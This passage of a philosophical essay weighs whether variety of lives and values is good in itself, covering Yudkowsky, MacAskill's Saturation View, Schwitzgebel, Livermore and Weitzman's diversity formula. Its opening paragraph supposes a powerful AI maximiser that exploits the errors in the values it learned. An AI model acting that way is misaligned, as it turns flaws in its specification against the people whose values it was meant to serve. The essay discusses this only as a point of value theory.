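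A successor could value novelty and still get it wrong. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who dislike repetition but consider a game new if a pixel is a slightly different shade. By human standards, they would be doing the same thing for ever. A rule against exact repetition would therefore be easy to write but nearly useless. The hard part is specifying which differences count. Grace's suggestion helps here, because people's reactions to films, games and conversations contain plenty of evidence about which differences they care about. One commenter replied that a powerful maximiser would find and exploit the errors in whatever it had learned. If so, the danger comes partly from how strongly the machine optimises, and a small error might do little harm in a machine that optimised less strongly.

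MacAskill has a different reply to Grace. Answering comments on the Forethought paper, he says that if variety matters as much as his Saturation View implies, an excellent future remains a narrow target. Even a future full of joyful and very different lives could fall far short if all were broadly human, with none alien or artificial. But readers who care about variety only enough to reject a future of one repeated experience have no reason to set the standard so high.

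### One complex value system, held by everyone

Suppose a million people score their days as the novelty-loving mind did, except that they give the bonus to anything that neither they nor anyone they know of has done before. They are always looking for something new, and before long no two of their lives are much alike. Their values might take a thousand pages to describe, with separate chapters on jokes, friendship and justice. But the same description fits everyone, so their values have no diversity. Complexity of value therefore doesn't imply diversity of values, any more than value pluralism does.

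Complex values don't guarantee varied lives. In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, Wei Dai describes an alien that has all the values of a typical human, plus a much stronger wish to fill the universe with orgasmium, matter arranged to feel pleasure and do nothing else. As long as this is impossible, the alien behaves much like anyone else. If a superintelligence inherits its values, the universe ends up nearly uniform, even though those values are as complex as before. Dai suspects that the same could be true of humans, because a galaxy's worth of resources would easily satisfy most of our desires, and the few that no amount of resources can satisfy would then shape the future.

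The argument from complexity of value to diversity of values needs the further premise that humans value, for its own sake, people holding different value systems. If they do, successors who kept every other human value but lost this one would be missing part of what humans care about. How bad that would be depends on how much weight this value has and whether it adds to the other values or multiplies them. A population that agreed on everything would frustrate the wish for diversity, which is why the shared-values world had to leave it out. People who have this wish would do better by their own standards if they all shared it and differed about other things.

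The usual lists of human values offer little support for the premise. Yudkowsky cites William Frankena's *Ethics* (1973), which lists things that people value for their own sake. The list includes knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, self-expression, and "adventure and novelty", but not other people having different values.

Yudkowsky may accept the premise. In *Value is Fragile* he says he would welcome a galactic civilisation of strange beings who form alliances "to pursue incomprehensible objectives". These beings probably wouldn't share one value system, although their objectives might be unfamiliar means to familiar ends. He argues that this civilisation won't appear by itself, because "only some humans" have the idea of embracing many kinds of mind, and a paperclip maximiser would not.

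The 2011 paper contains a similar reply to researchers who find it narrow-minded to want machines to share "our values". Those researchers want future beings to develop in their own way, and Yudkowsky points out that this wish is itself one of their values. Most possible machines would lack it, he argues, along with our sense that novelty and diversity matter. But his example is a universe full of paperclips, which has neither varied lives nor varied values, so we can't tell from it which of the two he would miss.

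He came closer around 2005 in a list of "New Humane Rights", which he quotes in the comments on Dai's essay. One is the right not to have an outside process narrow "the spread in your volition" (roughly, the range of things you might come to want) when you don't share the moral premises behind it. Another is the right to be "noticeably unique within a local world". The first protects people from interference, which nobody in the shared-values world has suffered. People there could also have the second, since they could be unique in their work, their friends and their sense of humour.

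The story about boredom does suggest how the premise could have become true. Groups whose members had different values may have discovered more, and people may then have come to prize the differences themselves, as they came to prize novelty. This is speculation, and even if it happened, people might not want to keep the preference. Similarly, a commenter in the discussion *What is human morals and metamorals?* argues that evolution also made having someone to fear and hate a strong motivation, but that most participants would rather be rid of it.

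Humans may not share a single set of values, although the phrase "human values" can suggest that they do. Another commenter on Dai's essay thinks it very likely that some people's moral preferences differ, and complains that Yudkowsky's definition of morality makes it hard to discuss such people. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), the conference version of his paper, Yudkowsky recommends that machines learn human values in detail and use them as a starting point for further reflection. If people's values differ, the machines' designers will have to decide whose values to start from. They could start from everyone's and keep the differences, which would preserve diversity of values even if nobody valued it for its own sake.

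## Thought experiments on whether diversity is good for its own sake

Philosophers who think diversity is good for its own sake rely on imagined cases because the usual lists of human values offer them little support. In these cases, variety benefits nobody, and the reader must judge whether it still seems worth having. In most of them, other things differ besides people's values, so the reader's answer may have little to do with values.

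### Moore's isolation test

The method goes back to the philosopher G. E. Moore. In *The Ideal*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he says that to find out whether something is good in itself, we should imagine it existing completely alone and judge whether its existence would be good. Things that are merely useful fail this test, because nothing else exists for them to be useful for. In an earlier chapter, *Hedonism*, Moore imagined two worlds that nobody would ever see. One had all the mountains, rivers and sunsets that people most admire, and the other was a heap of filth. He thought it better that the beautiful world should exist.

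Diversity is hard to isolate for this test because it requires at least two things that differ, and those things may have value of their own. Baum and Owe get around this by treating a whole collection as a single "group object". A frog and a human together have a degree of diversity, just as each has a weight. We can then imagine two collections in isolation, alike except that one is more diverse, and ask which is better.

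Moore's own theory allows for the extra value, because he held that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) explains, if two parts are worth *a* and *b* on their own, the whole is worth *a* + *b* + *c*, where *c* belongs to the combination and to neither part. Suppose two people have lives worth 10 each. Together they are worth 20 + *c*, and someone who thinks that moral diversity is good in itself must hold that *c* is larger when the two have different value systems. Neither life has to be any better, which fits the comparison between the shared-values and mixed-values worlds, where individual lives go equally well.

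### Cups, shoes and people in a space capsule

In Baum and Owe's first experiment, the universe is about to end and humanity can save three objects in an indestructible capsule, choosing from cups, balls and shoes. Nobody will ever see or use them, but Baum and Owe would still send one of each rather than three cups. They feel that a second cup adds less than the first, and a third adds even less.

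They worry that the objects in this case, as the last relics of human civilisation, may be valuable because of their relation to humanity, much as Napoleon's hat is valuable because it was his. They therefore replace the objects with a blargh, a criftula and a dombit, which have never existed before and which we know only to be different. They would again choose one of each. In a final version, a random process fills the capsule instead of a person, and they still hope for one of each. They confidently conclude that diversity is good in itself in at least some cases.

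They may be too confident, because the unknown objects give us another reason to want a mixture. Suppose one of the three kinds is wonderful and the other two are worthless. Three objects of the same kind would give us a one in three chance of three wonderful things, and otherwise none. One of each would guarantee us one. The average is the same, but a cautious person would prefer the mixture even without caring about diversity, and could hope for it just as much when the choice is random. We do know what cups and shoes are, but they are relics. A better version might use three equally fine pebbles, either all of one kind of stone or each of a different kind. Many people would probably still prefer three kinds, though perhaps only slightly.

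These objects have no lives or values, so the experiment doesn't compare the worlds we need to compare. The version with three people who hold diverse moral views comes much closer. But people sealed in a capsule can't lead very different lives, so this version mainly compares two worlds where lives are alike, the one with contented copies of one person and the one with monks who keep the same hours for different reasons. Someone might want the monks' values to differ because so little else about them does. If a second cup adds less than the first, another kind of variety might also add less to a world that already has divers, mathematicians and hundreds of languages.

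Baum and Owe are less sure that variety is good among bad things. If the capsule had to hold three people in excruciating pain, they tentatively think it would be better for all three to have the same type of pain. By the same reasoning, a world with several cruel value systems might be no better than a world with one, and could be worse.

### How much diversity, and at what cost

To test larger amounts of diversity, Baum and Owe imagine a box that makes its contents as diverse as possible and changes nothing else about them, including how useful their diversity is. They are torn about using it. If diversity is good, more of it should be better, but there seems to be a happy medium between monotony and chaos. They lean towards "more is better", partly because they suspect the happy medium appeals to our taste in art, and partly because very complex systems are hard for us to imagine.

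Katie McShane argued in 2016 that there could be too much biodiversity, because a natural world with too many different kinds of thing could have hardly any unity or cohesion. Baum and Owe reply that this harm is instrumental. An ecosystem with too many species stops working well, but the box rules out harm of this kind. McShane might answer that unity is good in itself. If it is, the box can't do what Baum and Owe say it does, because making its contents more diverse would also make them less unified.

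It is also unclear what the box would produce. If it gave everyone a common language and a second language of their own, the second languages could all be unrelated or could form a rich family. Baum and Owe want the overall pattern to be varied as well as the items in it. Given a hundred items, they would rather have 80 or 90 types, some with several members, than a hundred types with one member each. For a hundred people's values, this would mean that some people still shared their outlook with others.

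If we put the shared-values world into the box, its people's lives would change along with their values. To compare it with the mixed-values world, we would need a box that changed only values. Baum and Owe consider changing only languages but do not discuss changing only values. The happy medium looks more attractive for values than for languages, because people with almost no values in common might find it hard to care about the same things even if they could talk to each other.

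Their third experiment, the genie that could fill the cosmos with repeats of one pattern, compares diversity with other goods. Suppose, for illustration, that this uniform cosmos scores 100 for wellbeing and 0 for diversity, and a varied one scores 99 and 50. The author who would use diversity only as a tiebreaker has to choose the uniform cosmos. The other author, who would give diversity a small weight, would choose the varied cosmos if a point of diversity were worth more than a fiftieth of a point of wellbeing.

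The genie example doesn't test diversity of values separately, because the repeated pattern would make both lives and values alike, and the alternative could vary either or both. But if all diversity together has little weight, diversity of values probably has no more. Moore reached a similar view about the beautiful world that nobody sees. Later in *The Ideal*, he still thought its beauty had some value, but called that value negligible compared with the value of someone enjoying it.

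### The planet on the far side of the galaxy

Schwitzgebel's *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* imagines a planet, hidden by the core of the galaxy, that we will never see or affect, and asks what we would hope for there, for the planet's own sake. Would we prefer a sterile rock or a planet with life? Would we prefer only microbes, or the alien equivalents of reefs, bats and ferns? Would we want some of its creatures to be able to make art, invent games and wonder where the stars came from? Finally, would we want those creatures to have the same intellectual, aesthetic and ethical opinions or different ones? Schwitzgebel expects most readers to choose the richer planet each time, but says he has no argument against anyone who would prefer the rock.

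The earlier steps don't support the last one as much as they seem to. Readers who choose life over rock, or thinking creatures over microbes, are choosing something they probably value for reasons other than variety. Only the choice of reefs and forests over microbes is mainly about variety, and even there the variety comes with more complex life. By the last step, readers have chosen "more" three times and may do so again out of habit. Schwitzgebel also gives his diverse creatures more varied projects and describes them vividly, but he tells us only that the others agree.

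Readers are likely to compare a planet where lives and values are all alike with one where both vary. To isolate values, suppose a planet has reefs, artists and athletes, and its inhabitants enjoy arguing about physics and about which of their poets is best. But they all rank loyalty, truth, beauty and mercy the same way. Would it be better if they didn't? Some readers will still say yes, but the answer is much less obvious than it was when everyone on the uniform planet seemed to lead the same sort of life.

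Schwitzgebel gives two reasons not to make ethics an exception. The first is that ethics is indeterminate and full of tragic dilemmas, so often no single answer is best. He concludes that some diversity "should be permitted". But everybody could give the same acceptable answer, as with Berlin's conflicting goods, so we still need a reason to prefer a mixture.

His other reason, illustrated by the professor and the farmer, is that nobody can cleanly separate ethical values from the rest of a way of life. If he is right, anyone who wants varied tastes and callings must also accept some moral diversity. But we can accept moral diversity as a consequence of other things we want without wanting it for its own sake.

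A commenter on his post raised a problem with wanting diversity in moral dilemmas such as the trolley case, where pulling a lever kills one person but saves several. If pulling it is neither right nor wrong, we can hope that some people pull it and others don't. But if one choice is right, hoping for a mixture means hoping that some people do wrong. The commenter suggested wanting diverse paths to happiness, within moral limits. People in the shared-values world could have these too, as long as they all thought the paths worthwhile.

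### A world where everyone has the same taste

In *The art of being unselfish* (2002), the philosopher Alexander Nehamas argues against the view that judgements of beauty are simply true or false. If they were, he says, anyone who disagreed with a true judgement would be missing something, and in an ideal world everybody would have the same taste for the same reasons. Nehamas finds that world desolate and frightening. A world where everyone loved Shakespeare for the same reasons seems to him no better than one where everyone watched *Baywatch*. In the longer lecture on which he based the essay, he asks whether such a world would be any less repulsive than Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

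His explanation is that people's tastes form a style, which is part of their character, and having a style requires originality. People who let Martha Stewart choose everything for them might be perfectly happy with the results, but their taste would not be their own. So we admire a style partly because it differs from others.

But Nehamas also denies that difference "produces value on its own", which Schwitzgebel doesn't mention when quoting him. Nehamas thinks the value depends on particular features, such as those that set the painter Chardin apart from his contemporaries. In Moore's terms, he seems to place the value in the parts, each of which may be better for standing out, and not in *c*. Many distinctive people will make a diverse population, but he gives no reason to value its diversity apart from their individual distinctiveness.

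Readers of Nehamas compare a world where everyone has the same taste with one where tastes differ. If people spend their time on what they love, their lives will be more alike in the first world, so the two worlds differ in how people live as well as in what they value. The comparison also covers only taste, and people could agree completely about art while disagreeing about mercy.

Some of his examples do link taste to other values. He finds Norman Rockwell's paintings trite, but respects the critic Dave Hickey's admiration for them because it fits Hickey's populist, democratic outlook. He enjoys minimalism, but accepts that another critic, Michael Fried, rejects it for lacking the seriousness and conviction that Fried prizes. If distinctive tastes often grow out of distinctive values, the shared-values world would have fewer distinctive tastes. This is a good reason to want values to differ,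 but an instrumental one, because we would want the difference for the styles it makes possible.

### Robbers, prisoners and the poor

Critics have tried to find cases in which diversity seems worthless or bad. Baum and Owe report an argument by Patrick Shin (2009), who thinks it would be absurd to care whether a gang of bank robbers, their hostages, or a group of people funding disaster relief were racially diverse. Shin thinks racial diversity matters only in certain settings, such as education, and concludes that its value is not intrinsic.

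Baum and Owe reply that they would prefer three bank robbers to be racially diverse if those three were going to be the only people left in the universe and their lives would go equally well either way. They may be right that we overlook a small value when lives are at stake. During a robbery we want the hostages to survive, and it would be callous to think about how diverse they were. But Shin could answer that the capsule is also a special setting, because its passengers are all that remains of humanity. People of different races can share a value system, so neither side's example is much evidence about whether diversity of values is good.

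Mathieu Bouville (2008) points out that most prisoners are men, so making prisons more diverse would mean locking up more women. He and Sahotra Sarkar (2010) add that a healthy population becomes more diverse if some people fall ill, and a wealthy one if some become poor. Baum and Owe accept that other values can outweigh diversity, but this does not show that diversity has no value of its own. Illness and poverty also usually make lives worse, whereas the lives in our two worlds are equally good. To remove this difference, Baum and Owe compare two wealthy families with one wealthy family and one poor one, all equally happy. They are not sure which pair is better.

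They also distinguish differences of type from differences of amount. Conservationists want a variety of species, but nobody thinks that an ecosystem with 2,000 animals and another with 1,000 are better than two with 2,000 each just because the numbers differ. Poverty is a smaller amount of wealth, so the case for variety of types need not extend to it.

This reply creates a difficulty for diversity of values. A value system includes the weights that people give to different goods, and weights are amounts. Two people might both care about truth, mercy and beauty, and differ only in how much. If only differences of type matter, their disagreement may add nothing. It is also unattractive to say that a world gets better when some people care half as much about cruelty as the others. A defender of moral diversity could say that a different ranking is a different type of outlook, just as the same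 ingredients in different proportions can make bread or cake. That seems reasonable for the monk and the explorer, who organise their lives around different goods, but less so for people whose weights differ by a few per cent.

Another difficulty is that we may prefer what we are used to. Sparrow (2015), in *Imposing Genetic Diversity*, examines the common view that something valuable would be missing if every child were born "perfect". He argues that this view is much harder to accept once we ask whether we would want to increase genetic diversity in a population that began with less of it. *Valuable and Valueless Diversity*, a commentary on his paper, replies that a better account of which genetic diversity is valuable would have fewer troubling implications.

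Sparrow's test carries over to values. Suppose that the shared-values world already exists and that a painless treatment could give half its people a different value system while keeping their lives just as good and just as varied. Most of us would hesitate to use it. This might be because their agreement was not a loss, or because we think it wrong to alter people's values without a strong reason. We can remove the second explanation by supposing instead that either a shared-values planet or a mixed-values planet could form naturally, and asking which we would hope for. Someone who hopes for the mixed planet, but would not treat people who already agree, can still think that moral diversity is good but does not justify changing anyone's values.

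### Usefulness and the spectator

According to Baum and Owe, George Sher (1999) dismissed claims that social diversity has intrinsic value as personal opinions based on aesthetic taste. They answer that people also rely on intuition when they say that happiness or knowledge is good in itself, so Sher's objection would undermine a large part of moral philosophy. This answers the complaint that such claims are only opinions, but someone could accept intuitions in general and still think that the intuition about diversity is about beauty.

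Schwitzgebel agrees that diversity is beautiful, but says that beauty matters for the sake of a real or imagined spectator, and that diversity would be good on his planet even without one. But readers become spectators when they picture the planet, and they may favor diversity because a planet full of quarrels and odd projects is more interesting to picture. This is less of a problem when comparing the shared-values and mixed-values worlds, because the monk's and the explorer's days look the same in both, so a reader who still prefers the mixed-values world is unlikely to prefer it for that reason.

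The philosopher Walter Veit replied to Schwitzgebel that we too easily declare that the things we value have intrinsic value. One commenter on Veit's reply describes the mistake as moving from "many people strongly feel that this is good" to "this is good whether or not anyone values it". This is a serious problem for the claim that moral diversity is good in itself, but not for the claim that people value it for its own sake. Schwitzgebel had discussed a similar problem in *The Intrinsic Value of Self-Knowledge* (2015), where he imagined adding self-knowledge to an alien society and taking it away. He admitted he could not compel anyone to share his view, and said all inquiries into value face this difficulty. His method can at least give a negative answer, since he didn't care whether the aliens' planet had seas of iron in its core.

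Another commenter suggests that people respond to variety because it has long been associated with resilience and adaptability. As with the wish for novelty, this might explain the preference without making it a mistake. *The Saturation View: some responses* raises the less favorable possibility that the intuition is a "misfire", in which people value variety for its own sake although it matters only because it helps them explore and learn.

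We can try to tell these explanations apart by asking people who prefer the mixed-values world what they would miss in the other one. If someone says that nobody there would notice a moral mistake, we can stipulate that the inhabitants have another reliable way to find mistakes and see whether the preference disappears. Even if the preference remains, the result is not conclusive, because people may still be influenced by a benefit they have agreed to set aside.

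## Theories that count variety in the value of a population

People who think variety is good still have to decide how much wellbeing to give up for it. MacAskill and the legal scholar Livermore have each proposed a theory that ranks populations partly by how varied they are. Both theories need a way to measure variety and an explanation of how a world can be better when nobody in it is better off.

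### What the copied colonies lack

In Copied Colonies, a society chooses between many ships with copied founders and fewer ships with genetically unique founders. Livermore removes the practical reasons for choosing the unique ships. He stipulates that there are so many copied ships that they can be expected to produce more colonies in the end, even though different populations are safer because a disaster that ruins one might spare another. Total wellbeing is also higher with the copies. If the unique ships still seem better in some way, he thinks it is because their people's experiences differ more.

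Livermore calls his view heteric welfarism, from the Greek for "different". On this view, a world is better when its wellbeing is greater, more fairly shared, and spread over more kinds of experience. Only beings with experiences count, so he sees no moral difference between Moore's two uninhabited worlds, one beautiful and the other a heap of filth. But he does see some reason to save a species that experiences the world in an unusual way, and even to create new kinds of mind, including artificial ones if they can have experiences.

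To measure how varied a set of experiences is, Livermore suggests a formula that the economist Martin Weitzman proposed in *On Diversity* (1992). It starts from the distance between each pair of things. A single thing scores 0, and a larger set *S* scores

V(S) = the largest value, over all members *i*, of V(S without *i*) + d(*i*, S without *i*)

where d is the distance from *i* to its nearest neighbour among the rest. In other words, take out one member, find the score of what remains, and add the distance between the missing member and whichever remaining one is most like it. Do this for each member in turn and keep the highest total.

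Suppose two fishing colonies are a distance of 1 apart, and each is 10 from a mining colony. The two fishing colonies together score 1, and either one paired with the mining colony scores 10. All three together score 11, so the second fishing colony adds only 1. A hundred colonies all 10 apart would score 990, while a thousand exact copies of one colony would score 0.

In *What to Preserve* (1993), Weitzman applied the formula to the fifteen living species of crane, using genetic differences as distances. Experts he consulted thought the whooping crane and the Siberian crane equally likely to die out in the wild within fifty years. But the whooping crane has a relative only 29 units away, while the Siberian crane's nearest is 107 away, so by this rough measure losing the Siberian crane would reduce diversity more. Weitzman stressed that someone who wants to save the whooping crane because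 it is majestic is not talking about diversity.

Dowden (2011) points out in *An axiomatic approach to diversity* that two sets can tie even though one is more spread out, because the formula counts only the nearest neighbour. He also calculates that a set of three with distances 13, 8 and 21 scores 29. Livermore describes the calculation as always adding the nearest remaining member, which would give only 21. A more serious problem for diversity of values is that the formula ignores how many people belong to each type. If applied to value systems, a million people who agreed and one who didn't would score the same as a population split evenly between the same two value systems.

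We also have to decide whether to compare experiences or lives. Livermore imagines two worlds in which Abe, Betty and Caleb each have three experiences. In the first, each has X, Y and Z. In the second, Abe has X, Y and Z, Betty has X once and Y twice, and Caleb has X once and Z twice. Each experience occurs three times in both worlds, so if we compare experiences, the worlds are equally diverse. If we compare lives, the first world has no diversity because all three lives are the same. Livermore prefers to compare lives, partly because it is hard to say where one experience ends and the next begins.

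### Why most theories favour copies

MacAskill developed his theory with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. In the Forethought paper, he first shows why most existing theories rank Homogeneity, his world of exact copies, above Variety. Nearly all accept two principles. The first, Pareto, is that if two worlds contain the same people, and one is better for somebody and worse for nobody, that world is better. The second, Anonymity, is that two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of wellbeing.

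Suppose the population Variety contains a diver with a wellbeing of 100, a poet with 95 and a farmer with 90, while the population Homogeneity contains three copies of the diver.

1. Raise the poet and the farmer to 100 without changing the kind of life they lead. Two people are better off and nobody is worse off, so by Pareto the new world is better than Variety.
2. The new world has three people at 100, and so does Homogeneity. By Anonymity, they are equally good.
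3. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

The argument works for any number of people. Both principles depend only on levels of wellbeing, so it doesn't matter that one world has a poet and the other has only divers. Anyone who prefers Variety therefore has to reject at least one of the principles. MacAskill keeps restricted versions, which apply only when the two worlds contain the same kinds of experience or life. The first step still works, since the poet and the farmer go on living as they did, but the second fails.

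### A world of nine cells

On MacAskill's Saturation View, an experience adds less value to the world if there are already many others like it. He compares the range of possible experiences to a colour wheel lit by tiny lights. Each good experience sends current to the light at its own point and to those nearby. The more current a light already has, the less another unit brightens it.

His toy version has nine cells in a three-by-three square. The eight outer cells stand for kinds of experience that can be very good, and the central cell stands for experiences that are barely good. An outer cell shares its welfare equally between itself and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. A corner cell shares with three others, and an edge cell (one in the middle of a side) shares with five. A cell that receives *x* units has an illumination of *x*/(*x* + 1), which is 0.5 for one unit and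 0.75 for three, and never reaches 1. The value of the world is the sum of the illumination of all nine cells.

Suppose a world has 24 units of welfare, all in one edge cell. After sharing, six cells have 4 units each, so each has an illumination of 0.8 and the world scores 4.8. If each of the eight outer cells starts with 3 units instead, then after sharing the central cell has 5 units, each edge cell has 3 and each corner cell has 1.75. Their illuminations are about 0.83, 0.75 and 0.64, and the world scores about 6.38.

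| Where the welfare is | Total welfare | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 units in one edge cell | 24 | 4.80 |
| 240 units in the same edge cell | 240 | 5.85 |
| 3 units in each outer cell | 24 | 6.38 |
| 2 units in each outer cell | 16 | 5.59 |

A world with all its welfare in one edge cell scores below 6, however much welfare it has, because three cells remain dark. A world with welfare in all the outer cells can approach 9. Even with a third less welfare, the varied world scores 5.59 and the uniform one 4.80.

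The result depends on the amount of welfare as well as its variety. If we divide all the figures by a hundred, the uniform world scores about 0.23, and the varied world with a third less welfare scores only 0.16. With so little welfare, the value of each kind is far from its limit, so the total matters much more than the variety. MacAskill expects the same of ordinary populations. He thinks copies would lose much of their value only in enormous numbers, so the theory would rarely imply that people today should give up wellbeing for variety.

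The full theory replaces the nine cells with a continuous space of types. The intensity at a point is the sum of the welfare of all good experiences, each multiplied by a weight that shrinks with its distance from that point. Illumination rises with intensity but levels off. The value of the world is the integral of illumination over the space, with each region weighted by the most value it can hold, minus a similar sum for bad experiences.

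MacAskill also uses this structure to avoid what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. If we add up wellbeing, a large enough population of barely good lives is better than any population of excellent ones. In the toy version, barely good experiences light only the central cell, so they can't score more than 1 however many there are. MacAskill counts this as an argument for valuing variety.

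But the view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only if barely good experiences come in few kinds. A commenter on Forethought's summary of the paper calls this an ad hoc patch, since barely good lives might be as varied as excellent ones. MacAskill's paper answers first that some experiences, such as creative insight, can't be barely good. Its second answer is that we may draw the map to include only the variety we think worth having, and that our judgement that the Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant can help us decide what to include. The first answer has some force. If he relies on the second, he has built the result into the map, so avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion gives no independent support to valuing variety.

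### From one life to many

Most people would prefer a varied life to endless replays of their best experience. MacAskill argues that if we want variety within a life, we should also want it across lives. Like the philosophers C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare, he judges a world by imagining living through every life in it. Most of us would want that combined life to be varied. He doesn't think we must treat the two cases exactly alike, but he thinks variety across lives must matter at least somewhat.

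This is plausible for someone who already accepts Lewis and Hare's way of judging worlds. Others can point out that a person with a varied life experiences all of it. She can remember the sea when she is in the mountains, and both are part of the life she chose. Nobody lives through all the lives in a population, so a diver who has never heard of mountains gains nothing from the existence of climbers.

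Another commenter suspects that we count variety twice. If people in Homogeneity felt its sameness as a loss, their wellbeing would already be lower, but we are assuming that it isn't. The commenter adds that we may be unable to imagine a life that never becomes boring, because nobody has had one. This is a good reason to be cautious, but some people who prefer Variety may understand that nobody in Homogeneity is bored and still think that world is worse.

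MacAskill's other main argument is that many goods have special value when they first come into existence. Michelangelo's *David* is worth more than any replica, and the first journey to the South Pole was a greater achievement than the thousandth. He suggests that if copies of statues and achievements add less and less value, the same may be true of copies of experiences.

These examples have other explanations. We may prize the original *David* because Michelangelo carved it, and admire the first people to reach the Pole because they faced dangers that the thousandth traveller doesn't. A better test is something new with no famous maker and no difficulty to overcome. One commenter on the summary imagines a polar bear taking a route that no bear has walked before. The new route makes no difference to the bear's welfare, and the commenter doesn't care about it. Most of us would probably agree.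 A new kind of joy seems more important than a new route, but that may be because joy matters more than a route, whether or not it is new.

### Better for nobody

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks that Homogeneity is obviously better than Variety. Turning Homogeneity into Variety would mean making some people's lives worse without making anyone's better. The universe would be more varied, but nobody would benefit from that. Thornley quotes Nick Bostrom's remark that we should ask how good a utopia is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at.

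The toy version shows how much welfare people might have to give up for variety. Suppose eight people have 3 units of welfare each, all from the same edge cell. If each moves to a different outer cell and drops to 2 units, the score rises from 4.80 to 5.59. On the Saturation View, the world has improved even though each person has lost a third of their welfare.

MacAskill replies that anyone who prefers Variety already believes that the pattern of lives can matter, not only how good each life is. Strict Pareto would also rule out valuing art, knowledge or the natural environment apart from what they do for people. He adds that the same complaint could arise within one life. If someone chooses a varied life over endless repeats of their best moment, they could complain on a given day that the day might have been better. We would answer that the life as a whole is richer.

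The first reply shows that Thornley's principle excludes much more than variety, but Thornley may be happy to exclude those things too. The second reply is less convincing because my Tuesday self and I are the same person, and I chose the varied life for my own sake. The eight people in the toy version aren't parts of a larger person who gains what they lose. MacAskill suggests that the boundaries between people may not matter morally, so that all of us are in a sense living one life. Someone who believed this could answer Thornley, but it is a large claim to accept just to defend the value of variety.

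Someone who prefers the mixed-values world can make a much weaker claim. Livermore separates two parts of Pareto. Under Indifference, two worlds are equally good if everyone has the same wellbeing in both, while under Ordering, a world is better if somebody gains and nobody loses. Since people's lives go equally well in the shared-values and mixed-values worlds, anyone who thinks the mixed-values world is better must reject Indifference. They need to reject Ordering only if they would also give up some wellbeing for the mix of values. Someone who uses diversity only to break ties can therefore keep Ordering, and doesn't have to claim that anyone should be worse off for the sake of variety.

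### How strangers affect the value of a life

On either theory, the value of adding a person to the world can depend on people who have nothing to do with them. This conflicts with separability, the principle that we can ignore anyone who is the same in both of the options we are comparing. If we consider a single cell and ignore its neighbours, one unit of welfare raises the cell's illumination by 0.5 if it was dark, but by only about 0.0001 if it already had 99 units. The person enjoys the experience just as much either way. If the existing 99 units belong to aliens in another galaxy, we may not know they exist.

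MacAskill accepts this, because no theory can value variety and also ignore how an experience compares with others. He tries to limit the problem by supposing that each experience covers only a tiny part of the space of possible experiences. The lives of ancient Egyptians would then matter to our choices only if we were about to create very similar lives. If trillions of exact copies of Egypt had already existed, he thinks it would seem natural to create something new.

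This works for most choices that people face today. It helps less with the future the theory is meant for, in which successors might create enough minds to fill large parts of the space. An infinite universe would be harder still, because every region might already be full and nothing we did could add any value. MacAskill prefers to solve this with numbers that include infinitely small amounts, so that one more good life still makes a slight difference. That would restore the ranking, though the extra life would have almost no value compared with anything that fills a new region.

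A related worry is that we might have to favour unusual people. Livermore imagines a medicine that can save either a small group with a rare culture or the same number of people from a large, uniform group. His theory gives a reason to save the small group. He suggests that equal respect might outweigh this reason when lives are at stake. But he also suggests that diversity could be the deciding factor in who gets a scarce fertility treatment, since that choice also affects who will exist.

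MacAskill compares experiences instead of lives mainly to avoid favouring people with strange lives over ordinary people who are worse off, since even a person with an unusual life has many ordinary experiences. But if two patients are equally ill, a doctor who followed the theory would still have some reason to treat the one with rarer experiences ahead first.

A commenter on the theory raised a similar problem about wealth. If a billion people have equally comfortable lives and some extra money turns up, giving all of it to one person would create the world's first tycoon, a kind of life nobody has had before. MacAskill answers that a higher level of wellbeing doesn't count as a different type. The tycoon's experiences would have to differ in character, and if we hold variety fixed, making wellbeing more unequal never improves the world. But if the tycoon did have new kinds of experience,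 the unequal world could be better under the theory.

### Varied suffering

If variety makes good things better, it might also make bad things worse. MacAskill's default is to treat suffering in the same way as happiness and subtract it. In one of his examples, good experiences light the cells by a total of 4 and suffering lights them by 2, so the world scores 2. On this approach, 24 units of suffering score −4.80 if they are all in one edge cell and −6.38 if they are divided equally among the outer cells. A hell with many kinds of torture would therefore be worse than one with the same total suffering in which everybody suffers the same torture. MacAskill finds this somewhat plausible, but he is less sure of it than of the corresponding claim about happiness.

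A bigger difficulty is that suffering also saturates. If 24 units of suffering in one edge cell lower the score by 4.80, another 24 units in the same cell lower it by only about 0.53. If the world already contained enough similar suffering, it could be right under the theory to create a great deal more to add one barely good life. MacAskill calls this "cheap suffering" and considers problems of this kind the strongest argument against his theory. He could let suffering add up without limit while happiness still had a maximum, but then a tiny chance of enough suffering could outweigh a near-certain utopia.

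Livermore counts suffering the same whether it is common or rare. He points out that if unusual suffering added to a world's valuable diversity, we might have to prefer a life of strange misery to an ordinary happy one. His version is more attractive because a person in pain is no better off if others have felt the same pain. His version treats happiness and suffering differently, but he doesn't think we need to treat them alike.

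### Variety that nobody supplies alone

Variety might disappear even if everyone wanted it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes goods that many people want to exist for moral reasons but nobody cares about enough to pay for alone. In its main example, a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with something everybody values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values their own simulations a thousand times as much, so if they act separately, they will all choose simulations. If they agree to fund the common good instead, each gets a million times as much of it as they could have created alone, and by their own standards they are a thousand times better off.

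MacAskill suggests that variety could be a good of this kind. Suppose a million people can each choose either the best known life, which is worth 100 to them, or one of a million unusual lives, each worth 99. Everyone also cares slightly about the variety of the world, so each unusual life that somebody lives is worth 0.001 to everyone. A person who chooses an unusual life loses 1 and gains 0.001 from the extra variety, so nobody chooses one, even though each person would lose 1 and gain 1,000 if they all chose different unusual lives.

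Each person would be happiest living the best kind of life while everyone else lived unusual ones. This is a free-rider problem, and Forethought doubts that even very advanced technology would make it easy to solve by voluntary agreement. Governments usually solve such problems with taxes. They might tax the most popular way of life and subsidise rare ones, though people might reasonably resent paying extra to live as they like.

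Thornley's objection doesn't apply to this example, because everyone gets more of what they want. For the same reason, the example doesn't show that variety is good in itself. Variety matters here because people care about it, and if they stopped caring, they would have no reason to give up anything for it. The example also works in the shared-values world, where everyone could value a variety of lives. Agreement might even help, since Forethought notes that people with no values in common could not coordinate in this way.

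### Where values appear on the map

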